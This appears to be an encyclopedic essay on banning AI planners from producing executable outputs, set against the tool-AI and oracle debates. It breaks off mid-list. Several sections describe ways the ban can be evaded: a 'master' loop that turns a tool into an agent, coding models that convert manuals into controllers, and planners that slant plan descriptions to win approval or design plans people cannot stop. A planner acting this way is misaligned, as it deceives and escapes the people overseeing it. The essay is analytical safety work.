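# Banning AI planners from producing executable outputs, and how the ban can be evaded

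## What the ban covers and why it was proposed

An AI planner is a system that takes a goal and outputs a way to reach it. The output ban is a safety rule for very capable planners. It allows a planner to give advice, designs and written procedures, but nothing that runs by itself, such as a program or a file ready for a fabrication machine. Supporters of such rules hope to use a powerful planner's answers while leaving every action to humans. Critics argue that people following long and exact enough instructions become a kind of machine, so the ban excludes software but still allows written instructions that are equivalent to it.

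### What a planner does

The everyday example is a route finder. Google Maps takes a destination, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one; the driver does the driving. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a far more general system on the same pattern and sketched it as a short loop of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, reproduced the loop in order to criticise it. The program first builds a scoring function U from the user's request. It then takes each possible action a, predicts the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D, scores that outcome, and keeps whichever action has the highest score:

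a* = argmax over a of U(f(a, D))

The last line of the loop reports a*. If it carried out a* instead, the planner would be an agent, the usual word in this literature for a system that acts on its own choices.

No real planner checks every possible action. Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, pointed out that even a route finder uses search methods that skip most of the map, and that some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. For open-ended problems, he expected a planner to find a good answer at best. The answer it finds depends partly on the goal and partly on which answers the search method produces easily, so the person asking may have little idea beforehand what sort of plan to expect.

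### Why a harmless goal can call for something that acts on its own

Suppose a town asks a planner how to keep its drinking-water reservoir free of algae for ten years. The town has a small waterworks staff, a pump house and a modest budget. Algae thrive in warm, still, nutrient-rich water, and the town can limit their growth by adding an algicide, mixing the water, or keeping fertiliser out of the streams that feed the reservoir.

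A dosing timetable written in the first year would not work, because nobody can predict which summers will be hot, when a storm will wash fertiliser off the fields, or when a pump will fail. A fixed dose would be too weak in some weeks, and in others it would waste chemicals and poison fish. An effective plan therefore needs a part that, for ten years, repeatedly measures the water, compares the reading with the target and picks the next dose. That part is an autonomous component if, once the plan is in operation, it observes results and chooses each action without outside approval.

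A person could fill the role if the town let them act on their own judgment. But software costs less than a night shift and can respond at any hour, so a planner that scores plans by clean water per unit of money will tend to rank a plan with a software controller near the top. This can happen even if the planner has no harmful goal.

For this reason, writers on the subject often use innocent requests as examples. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* uses a plan to cure cancer. In *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, a researcher asks a question-answering model how to get a lot of paperclips, and the model answers with code that develops into an agent once it runs.

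Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by a bolder argument. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he predicted that a very intelligent planner's best plans would read like a list of assorted tasks (implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician) and would quite probably amount to typing a sequence of commands. His follow-up, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), argues that the best plan makes the most effective use of the owner's resources, including the planner itself, which is unusually good at getting things done. So for almost any goal, a top-scoring plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, or to copy its software into one.

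In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that a system ordered to do one finite thing and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. The reply was that an order to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. That seems right, but the same discussion includes the admission that the argument holds for certain only in a toy setup, and that how far it applies in the real world is a much longer question. The reservoir case requires only a job that lasts long enough for the world to change in the meantime, not a superintelligent planner or one that counts itself among the town's resources.

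### The rule and the reason for it

The output ban allows the planner to recommend continuous control of the reservoir but not to supply the controller. A controller is an executable artifact, meaning an output that a machine can run or build from with no further human decision. "Decision" here has to refer to what the artifact does once it is running, because someone still has to install a program and switch it on.

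A plan has no effect until an executor carries it out, and an executor can be a person, an organization, a program or a machine. If the planner cannot supply a working agent along with the plan, a person has to come between the plan and its effects. That person can ask what a step is for, refuse it, or stop halfway if the results look wrong. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (2014), notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists this reliance on humans in all goal-directed behaviour as a drawback of tools, since humans may be slow and scarce compared with AI. Defenders of the output ban see keeping humans involved as its purpose.

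The ban covers files for fabrication machines as well as programs, because a machine that makes things can make an agent or part of one. Armstrong wrote in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a confined AI with access to a manufacturing base would have a great many clever ways to escape. He thought these were worth closing off even though the AI could still try to persuade someone to let it out.

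The rule restricts only what the planner outputs, so the planner can still write and run code while it works. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the problem and writing and running programs. Yudkowsky argued that a planner able to beat human solutions would also have to do original computer science and write its own code. Under the ban, a strong planner would write and run programs constantly but hand over only prose and drawings.

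*When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's own work has changed. From 2023 to 2025, its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors by hand. Since 2025, coding agents have written and edited the code themselves, sometimes whole files at a time. An output ban today would rule out both the agents' files and the earlier snippets, since a snippet is a program even if a person pastes it in. Commercial incentives work strongly against such a ban. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI laboratories are building agents on purpose because users want them and investors are excited about them.

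### Where the idea comes from

The output ban has no founding paper or single author. It belongs to a family of proposals, also of unclear origin, that would keep an AI's intelligence but take away its power to act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the phrase "tool mode" to Karnofsky's July 2011 notes on a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, but adds that somebody had probably proposed the idea before.

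Tool AI is Karnofsky's term for an AI that calculates the best action and reports it instead of taking it. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions; LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. The two overlap because Bostrom's oracle, as *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, could be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a full agent whose only permitted act is to answer. Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle, meaning an oracle whose answers are plans.

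Advice-only systems are the members of the family that tell people what they ought to do. The LessWrong entry calls such a system an Advisor and considers it no easier to make safe than an AI that fully understands human values. This is discouraging because advice is the kind of output that leaves people most free. More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a related non-agentic system called "Scientist AI", which learns to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it and could also serve as a guardrail on other AIs.

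The closest rule to the output ban in this literature comes from Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019): "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Byrnes liked the rule because it was simple and because outside auditors might at least be able to check it. He proposed it with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a warning that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

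Byrnes's rule restricts only the channel a planner uses, while the output ban also restricts content. This difference matters because a screen can display a program's text like any other text. Under his rule, a planner could display the complete dosing software for the reservoir, and an employee could copy it into the pump controller. Oracles in general have the same gap, since someone can ask which code a robot should run and put the answer into the robot. The output ban closes this gap, but it requires someone to judge what each output is, which is harder than checking that a machine has no cable to the outside.

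### Four kinds of output

Ranking outputs by discretion, meaning the choices a plan leaves to its executor, makes that judgement easier. The town could get four kinds of answer about its reservoir.

Advice leaves the reader the most choice. The planner might tell the council that fertiliser from farms upstream is feeding the algae, that paying farmers to leave strips of grass along the streams would do more than any chemical, and that the waterworks should keep some algicide in reserve. The council decides whether and how to act on these recommendations. It can pay the farmers, negotiate with them, ask a university for a second opinion or do nothing.

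A design describes something that someone must still build. Here it might be a set of drawings for a dosing station, showing the pump size, the sensor type and where each goes. The town has less to decide than before, but an engineer must still choose suppliers and fit the drawings to the actual shoreline, and can ask what a valve is for before ordering it.

With a procedure, the planner sets out what to do and in what order. The town receives a manual for the waterworks staff. Each morning the operator takes samples at fixed points, notes the temperature and the algae count, finds the matching entry in a table and adds the dose printed there. If the count hasn't fallen after two days, the operator uses a different table. A person still performs every step, but the planner made most of the judgements when it wrote the tables.

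The executable artifact is dosing-control software that reads the sensors, computes the dose and opens the valve. The staff may not learn that it has been dosing until the algicide runs out.

The output ban permits the manual but forbids the software. The ranking is only rough, since a design that specifies every bolt can leave less open than a procedure that tells the staff to dose as needed. The line between procedure and artifact is also awkward, because the manual and the software may contain the same tables and differ only in whether a person or the program looks up the answer. In the discussion below *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter asked whether a troubleshooting guide with many if-then-else branches is an agent, and answered with a flat no. That is clearly true of a booklet on a shelf, but less clearly true of the booklet together with an operator who follows every instruction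 in it.

### The objection

The main objection to the ban is that instructions can be so detailed that whoever follows them no longer decides anything. The instructions and the follower together then do what the forbidden software would have done, so the plan still has an autonomous component.

Three kinds of executor could carry out the planner's manual: people, organizations, and later software or machines. The most obvious is the operator who follows the manual. An organization such as a water authority can keep a manual in force for ten years while everyone who first read it retires or moves on, and it can split the steps among departments so that no employee sees the whole. A contractor could also give the manual to a coding model and ask for a controller that does what it says, and the town would then have the program that the planner was not allowed to write. *LLMs as a planning overhang*,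 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that people will build AI agents anyway, and that improvements to today's language-model planning tools will also make those tools work better for the agents.

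## The case for letting AI planners give only advice and designs

The best-known argument for a planner that only reports comes from Karnofsky (2012). *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* recommended against funding the institute, which hoped to work out goals that a very powerful AI could safely pursue on its own. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that switching on the AI would stake everything on an untested theory. A planner that reported to people would let them test its ideas one at a time.

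### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky's tool and agent both first search for the action that scores highest on some parameter P, and they differ only in what they do next. The agent takes the action, while the tool gives a user-friendly summary of the calculation that covers what the action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. If programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it, they can keep all the intelligence and replace the execution with a report.

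Karnofsky thought that an AI that acts on its choices could usually be built to display its options instead. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before carrying any out. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* objects that most software acts without asking anyone, as a car does when it changes its fuel mix. But this describes what programmers usually choose to build, and Karnofsky's argument requires only that they could choose otherwise.

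Karnofsky's loop of code comes from an email of 18 May 2011, a year before the essay. The email is part of an exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later released. Jaan Tallinn is a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute's work. Karnofsky imagined that the loop's reporting function, `report($leading_action)`, would break the chosen action into parts and show the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions, and that the user could then add a constraint and run the search again. He said that only the function that predicts outcomes had to do anything that existing people and computers could not.

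The data in the loop are fixed, and Karnofsky's tool would report what further data it could use and why, rather than collect the data itself. This answers an objection he had often heard, that a planner needs information and that gathering information is already a way of acting. The reservoir planner might recommend a summer of nitrate readings from the streams, and the town would decide whether to pay for them. Karnofsky expected people to drop some of these reviews, one field at a time, once experience had shown that a given step worked as intended.

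Neither of the tool's instructions is to make P large in the real world, so Karnofsky called it a category error to say such a program wants anything. The program might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively. The rest of the case depends heavily on this claim.

### What the human step buys

The most obvious benefit is that people can compare plans before any is carried out. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which finds two high-scoring plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent that ranked killing everyone first would do it, while a tool would list both plans and people would choose the cure. Armstrong expected real lists to be much longer and much worse, with many variations on mass killing and perhaps no good plan at all. Even such a list would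 be useful, because the designers would learn that the AI had misunderstood them and could correct it before anything happened.

People can also stop following a plan partway through. Armstrong imagined a plan to kill a list of named people one after another. An agent could work through the list, but people following it would grow suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. In the reservoir case, a waterworks operator who sees dead fish on the second morning can close the valve without knowing what is wrong with the dosing table.

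Limiting AI planners to advice and designs causes delay, which matters more for some decisions than for others. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute, separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading leave no time for a person to decide, so competition will push people to hand them to machines. Strategy unfolds more slowly, and a strategy that people have approved can still include fast responses. US nuclear planners, for example, spent decades revising plans that provide for immediate counterstrikes. Drexler concludes that leaders lose little by keeping the strategic choices, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

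This only partly helps the output ban. The town council can easily spend a month deciding whether to pay farmers for grass strips. But dosing can't wait that long, and under the ban the town needs staff to do it or a conventional controller that its own engineers have written.

The person who acts on a planner's proposals can also be held responsible for the result. An engineer who signs the drawings for a dosing station risks her reputation and perhaps her licence, and a court can ask her what she checked. Drexler observes that in biomedical research, law and institutional rules already require human oversight of areas such as animal experiments and clinical treatment, and he counts that oversight as part of the task. A planner that gives its proposals to a responsible person fits into arrangements like these without any new law.

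These benefits depend on who uses the planner. In the emails, Karnofsky conceded that his planner would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, because it would help that user get whatever they wanted. He thought it would be safe with a user who had good intentions and, in particular, was willing to let other people check their power. Tallinn raised a separate objection, that somebody could turn the planner into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it for the best next move and carries out each answer. Asked whether this would be easy, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

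Byrnes accepted that such a barrier might be low but argued that it was still worth having. If a laboratory has built an agent that asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee needs only to delete the part that asks. Turning a system that answers questions into one that acts in the world should take more work, though he admitted that it was hard to judge how much more. He also answered the objection that companies will always be tempted to build agents because agents get more done. He argued that people will be tempted by a more powerful and less safe design at every level of safety, so society has to agree to stop at some point. He proposed stopping at systems that answer questions, since these could already provide much of the benefit, including advice on how to build a safe agent.

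### Planning as a design service

Karnofsky drew his evidence from the software of 2012. Drexler asked how a far more capable planner could work, and used engineering design as his example because design is a kind of planning that fits limited materials, time and money to a limited purpose.

In Drexler's design system, a conversational interface takes in the client's words and sketches. Another component turns these into a technical specification, consulting the client about objectives and constraints. The core of the system is a cycle that proposes candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, and a library stores earlier designs for reuse. The resulting designs are screened and compared with competing ones before anyone builds them. Drexler argues that no component has the job of improving itself or steering the state of the world. Each does a bounded task,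 and a component that did anything outside its task would be less efficient, so developers would tend to remove it.

Human oversight adds value in this scheme because a design service exists to find out what the client wants. Drexler (2018) gives a military example in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report. A commander planning an operation must weigh its effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion. Drexler expected commanders to reject a system that guessed at the right balance, and instead to ask for several very good plans that strike it differently and choose among them.

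The talk also gives an example of great intelligence without agency. A translation program takes in one string of characters and puts out another. It would translate better if it knew more about chemistry, history and human motives, but even if it knew more about all of these than any person does, it would still be a function from text to text.

Translation is an easy case, however, because a translator does not need to get anything done, while a planner's whole output concerns what people should do next. Drexler acknowledged that the difference between an oracle and an agent can blur for planners, since an oracle inevitably affects the world through its clients' actions. He cared about how the planner chooses its advice.

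### The best plan and the most persuasive plan

A planner could choose its advice by either of two rules. It could pick the plan that would turn out best if the client followed it, or it could pick the plan whose display will have the best effect, taking into account that the client may say no. Write v for the value of a plan if the client follows it and p for the chance that the client accepts it. If a refused plan is worth nothing, the two scores are:

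best if followed: v

best effect when shown: p × v

Suppose the reservoir planner has found two plans. Plan A is to pay farmers to leave grass strips along the streams. It would be worth 10 units of clean water, but the council dislikes paying farmers and would accept it only 30% of the time. Plan B is to buy algicide. It would be worth 6 units, and the council would accept it 90% of the time.

| What the council sees | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Score: best if followed | Score: best effect when shown |
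|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described plainly | 10 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Plan B, described plainly | 6 | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |
| Plan A, with its costs played down | 10 | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |

The first rule selects A and the second selects B. Recommending B is not a serious problem, and a tactful human adviser might well do the same. Under the second rule, however, the planner can triple plan A's score by misleading the council about the cost, as the last row shows. The misleading version then scores higher than every honest one. Under the first rule, the planner gains nothing by deceiving the council, because A scores 10 whether or not the council is likely to agree.

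Drexler's general principle is that the expected value of an outcome, given that someone takes an action, doesn't depend on how likely they are to take it. Choosing advice by the results it would have if accepted therefore creates no built-in incentive to manipulate the client. He didn't claim the argument was new. It supports Karnofsky's belief that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and it shows what a designer must do to make that belief true.

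The first rule has a drawback, because a planner that recommends only A will leave the town with nothing 70% of the time. Drexler proposes showing a set of options with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each, and dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If the council sees both plans, takes A 30% of the time, and accepts B in 90% of the remaining cases, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 6 = 6.78. That is more than either plan achieves alone when honestly described. The real figure would depend on whether a council that dislikes A is still as willing to accept B, but showing several options can recover much of the value lost under the first rule without any attempt to steer the choice.

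"If followed" has to mean that people carry the plan through to the end, not just that they accept it. The reservoir plan runs for ten years, and the council could accept it in January and abandon it in June. If the planner scores a plan by what happens after the council first says yes, a plan that keeps the council from changing its mind will score higher, so the scoring again rewards manipulation. *Tools versus agents* describes the extreme case, in which a planner judged on real results can propose only plans that people won't stop, so its designers have in effect asked it for seductive ones.

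That assumption raises a further problem, which Armstrong discussed under counterfactuals. If the planner is certain that people will reject a plan, it has to predict the results of something that will never happen, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way of defining the right answer. The AI could then describe the plan in any way at all. Acceptance can also be evidence about the people who accept. Perhaps only a rich council would agree to plan A, and a planner that reasons carelessly would then credit the plan with the benefits of being rich. Drexler's principle holds when the planner treats acceptance as a switch that someone sets from outside, and its designers would have to build it that way.

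### What happens when people grade the plans

A more practical objection is that developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can't wait ten years to see whether the reservoir stays clear, so they grade the text. Their grades depend partly on how good the plan is and partly on how well it reads, and training strengthens whatever raises the grades. A developer can therefore specify "best if followed" as the target and still end up with a system shaped by p as well as v.

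The market can have the same effect without any raters. Drexler warned that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He said competition already favoured AI systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and he expected this to continue unless something effective pushed back. He showed that a planner can be free of this pressure, but he forecast that many won't be.

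Defenders of the distinction between planning and persuading sometimes imagine a newly built planner whose owner asks it, for fun, for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. It searches for plans that yield paperclips and prints the best one. The printed plan isn't designed to make its reader produce paperclips, because nothing in the search refers to the reader. Critics grant this for a new machine but expect that it will eventually print something manipulative and its owner will correct it, and that each correction will tie the planner's output more closely to how people react. Defenders answer that a search program has no hidden goal that such corrections could strengthen. That seems right for a program whose scoring rule people wrote by hand and then left alone, but the answer is much weaker for a system that learned its scoring rule from people's reactions.

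In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he thought some uses of AI were less dangerous because they amount to "solving intellectual problems" rather than achieving outcomes in the world. He expected that a system that had mainly learned to predict would lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals. He saw the language model GPT-3 as partial evidence, since it could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied: "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He compared Ngo's hope to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

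The comparison partly holds for planners, because a planner that can predict how farmers will respond to a payment can probably also predict how councillors will respond to a paragraph. But the argument about acceptance requires only that the planner's score give no credit for persuasion, even if the planner is capable of it. The disagreement is over whether training can keep a system from using an ability it has, and neither a definition nor the example of GPT-3 can settle that.

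If training doesn't keep persuasion out completely, a small remainder does little harm to the choice of plan. Suppose the planner's score is 99% "best if followed" and 1% "best effect when shown". With a weight of w on the second rule, a plan's score is (1 − w) × v + w × p × v. In the reservoir example, A outscores B until w passes 62.5%, so a 1% weight doesn't change the choice. More generally, since p lies between 0 and 1, every plan's score lies between (1 − w) × v and v. With w at 1%, the winning plan must therefore be worth at least 99% as much as the best one available.

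A weight on acceptance can do much more harm to the description than to the plan. Plain and slanted descriptions of plan A have the same v, so even a tiny weight on acceptance is enough to make the planner choose the slanted one. The council would then get an excellent plan with a slanted description. Because the council relies on the description to compare plans and refuse bad ones, the slant undermines the expected benefits of the human step.

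Drexler's report suggests a partial solution in which people are asked about outcomes instead of advice. Developers could train a separate model to predict what people approve and disapprove of, and use it to drop plans with side effects that people would clearly hate. Such a filter would judge a plan by effects such as dead fish, however the proposal was worded. But people still need to be told what a plan would do, and for a complicated plan, an AI will probably be the one telling them. Armstrong gave the example of a planner whose summaries count as good if people in the future would agree that they were. Its top plan might be to kill everyone and call it "cure all humans". He concluded that the ability to summarize was nearly the whole problem, and that a tool AI seemed slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". This may be correct for a superintelligent planner that nobody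 can check, but a dosing plan is much easier to check because a second engineer can test it against last summer's readings.

### Scientist AI and acting on its answers

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most developed recent proposal of this kind, and it removes even the search for good plans. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain the data and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of their own uncertainty. If asked whether grass strips will halve the algae, the system should reply with a probability based on the evidence. It has no v to maximize, and its answer should not depend on whether the council will like it.

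Some critics say that oracles, AI systems that only give advice, stop being safe as soon as anyone uses them. They argue that a laboratory that runs the experiments an oracle suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, turns the oracle into an agent that acts through the laboratory. A milder version of this argument is that the model alone is not an agent, but the model together with the way people use it might be.

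The reply to the stronger version is that an oracle lacks the property that makes agents dangerous, even though people who act on its answers cause different outcomes from people who don't. A powerful agent selects its outputs to bring about a certain outcome, even when people try to prevent it, so its outputs must depend on how people will respond. An oracle selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond. Suppose a council distrusts its adviser so much that it does the opposite of whatever the adviser recommends. An agent aiming for clear water would recommend more fertiliser, so that the council would use less. An oracle would give the same forecast it would give a council that trusted it, and the town would suffer because the council ignored it.

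The one recognised exception is predictions that come true because people believe them, since the truth of these answers does depend on how people react. Counterfactual oracles, which answer as if nobody will read the answer, are an attempt to deal with this. Both sides also agree that people can give an oracle agency, either by connecting it to the world in a loop, so that it sees the result of each step and proposes another, or by asking it for plans. The defender of oracles considered the loop as dangerous in principle as an AI trained to pursue long-term goals, and a written plan much less dangerous. The critic thought the plan was plausibly less worrying but was not certain.

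A planner under the output ban falls between the two. If it follows Drexler's first rule, it passes the test of the suspicious council, because it recommends the same plan whether the council means to obey, refuse or do the reverse. But it still selects the plan's contents for their effect on the world, including on people other than the reader. If the planner assumes that the council will follow the plan faithfully, the best plan for the reservoir might include a misleading leaflet for the farmers.

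## The argument that the plan is dangerous whoever carries it out

The misleading leaflet would do the same harm whether the planner printed it or a council clerk did. Critics of tool AI and oracles generalise from cases like this, arguing that the danger lies in the plan itself, so a rule about who carries it out gives little protection. They usually treat three claims as one: that a plan has the same effects whoever carries it out, that most plans that would achieve a very hard goal are harmful, and that people can't recognise the harmful ones by reading them. Any of these could be true without the others, and they don't count equally against the output ban.

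### Putting a person between the plan and the world

In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show, and why it should matter that the output passes through humans on its way to the Internet or to a machine that makes proteins. His example was a superintelligence that designs nanomachines, or molecular-scale machines. It could send a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory that makes the matching protein, or a person could read the sequence and retype it into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the two.

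Yudkowsky had long tried to make this point without mentioning minds, by asking people to picture a time machine. The idea came from an unpublished story of his in which time travel has to be consistent, so a traveller's journey must bring about the events that send him back. In the story, this requirement kills the people who built the machine, because they would have prevented the journey if they had lived. The machine has no thoughts or feelings about them. Yudkowsky then asked people to imagine a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If it is a fact about the world that killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, the machine will emit the output that kills them, without having anything we would call a motive.

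Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison exaggerates what a superintelligence could do, since a time machine could pick winning lottery tickets but a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. He used it because people tend to imagine that a superintelligent planner would miss options they can see themselves. If a person can think of a way to get a certain number of paperclips, a strong enough planner will find that way or a better one.

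The claim that a plan is dangerous whoever carries it out is correct for anyone who follows the plan exactly. If the reservoir plan calls for opening a valve at six o'clock, the water gets the same dose whether a timer or an employee opens it. But the person retyping the DNA sequence is a special case, because she has no discretion and probably can't tell what the sequence is for. Her example shows that a rule like Byrnes's, which only confines the planner to a screen, is not enough. The output ban would forbid the sequence itself as an executable artifact. The planner could still describe what the protein should do and how a biologist might look for one, and the biologist would have to use her own judgment.

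Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be as indifferent to results as the part of the brain that recognises objects, which doesn't seem to pursue any outcome. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, since a plan is a path to a chosen outcome whatever produced it. Ngo then described a planner that takes any situation and goal, including hypothetical ones, and outputs a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system made sense, and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous" because it wasn't trying to change our own world.

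He worried that training a system on imaginary situations might not make it care only about imaginary situations, just as natural selection for having descendants didn't produce animals that explicitly aim to have them. He also worried that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers, and that anyone could describe the real world to the planner and label it hypothetical.

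Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that the planner only describes plans, while the feared agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference but thought it was a small one, because a single line of code outside the planner could remove it. Tallinn's "master" program was the same idea. But the output ban makes that line of code harder to write, because a command that can run a program can't carry out forty pages of advice on paying farmers for grass strips unless some other system can turn the advice into actions.

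### Most of the plans that would work

The claim about executors gives no reason to expect a harmful plan. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave one in a dialogue that the LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrased in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Wentworth imagined a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argued that most would fail, that most of those that might succeed involve acquiring resources and power because these help with almost any goal, and that most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values.

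Wentworth's argument rests on how much information it takes to specify something. "Pursue the goal by whatever means work" is a short instruction. Human values take much more information to describe, so few of the plans that satisfy the instruction will happen to respect them too. He emphasised that he was only listing plans and had said nothing about an agent that chooses or acts. In his view, the difficulty is in searching for a good plan, which an oracle that only prints plans also has to do.

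He thought people who trust oracles imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half reasonable. An optimist in the dialogue proposes to inspect the plans and discard any that are unfriendly. The reply is that she might not be able to tell which are unfriendly, and would have to read a great many before she reached a good one. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans might not help either, since it could produce plans that hide their flaws.

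In his notes on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares gave the example of a plan for a technology start-up that succeeds nearly every time anyone tries it. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways of dealing with whatever goes wrong. It might explain how to analyse competitors' psychology extremely well and put pressure on their weak points. Soares thought such a plan was frightening regardless of its source, because it keeps pushing events back towards its target, and its reliability doesn't guarantee that the target is good.

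Soares compared a plan like this to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing in fog and redirecting itself around mirrors. People who try to stop the plan or change its aim are further obstacles, like the fog and mirrors. He considered it very unnatural to ask for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them. His point counts against one of the main benefits of the human step, which is that people can stop halfway. For example, a reservoir plan selected because it reliably lasts ten years might begin with a contract that the town can't afford to break.

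Rob Bensinger made a more extreme claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute). He imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans in some formal language that would achieve a technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as a fast-running copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger claimed that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone. He argued that the plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats, so the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on some special feature of agents.

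The argument relies on a button that carries out every step of a plan, including steps that any person would refuse. The output ban exists to prevent such a button, so the argument is a poor guide to the ban. It still applies to plans whose harmful steps look harmless to the people taking them.

A more general problem is that nobody draws plans at random. Nearly every random string of computer code would crash, but we can infer little from this about the programs people use, because programmers chose them. In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human plans don't look like random draws either, and that this is evidence against expecting random-looking plans from other systems produced by optimisation. Others pointed out that language models learn from human writing and may well pick up human habits of planning. A commenter more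 sympathetic to the argument suggested a weaker claim, that a large neural network's plans will differ from a person's far more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This is easier to believe, but it makes the danger depend on how developers train a particular system, which Bensinger meant his version to avoid.

Ngo disliked the framing for a different reason. He worried about agents that try to achieve goals, and Bensinger had called worrying about "agents" a misconception. Another commenter asked why most plans would be lethal, even if they were drawn at random from those that succeed.

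That last question can't be answered without a way to count plans. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* wanted to limit Wentworth's claim to simple plans. The commenter argued that for any plan that amounts to building a powerful AI and handing it the problem, there should be another, perhaps very complicated, plan that spells out everything the AI would have done. The reply was that a finite list of plans wouldn't contain such complicated ones. In an infinite list, "most" means nothing without a rule that gives some plans more weight than others, and that rule would already favour simple plans.

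Another commenter showed how the permitted output affects the count. Suppose the planner may output only a chemical mixture for injection into cancer patients. A mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that take over the world and then research a cure, but such mixtures would need an enormous number of coordinated parts, so they would be rare among the mixtures that work. A much more common failure would be a drug that kills the patient along with the cancer. Now suppose the planner outputs a program that runs on a server. The program has to gain a good deal of influence before it can affect any patient, and it could then easily go on to seek more.

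This is probably the best argument for the output ban in the exchange, although the commenter wasn't discussing the ban and expected economic pressure to produce agents anyway. Forbidding some kinds of output can make harmful plans rarer among the plans that work. The ban rules out the program on the server but still allows prose addressed to people, who can do almost anything, so it narrows the choice of plans much less than a rule that allowed only drug recipes.

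The output ban also has a drawback. The planner cannot supply a powerful AI to solve the problem, so it must either tell people to build one or spell out everything the AI would have done. The commenter who wanted to limit the claim to simple plans suggested that the hard problems might be exactly the ones where spelling this out makes the plan far more complicated.

### From chess to taking over the galaxy

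Ngo's reply to Wentworth was to leave the argument as it stood and change the task. In the discussion below *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he replaced "cure cancer" with each item on a list:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
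- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend
- take over the galaxy

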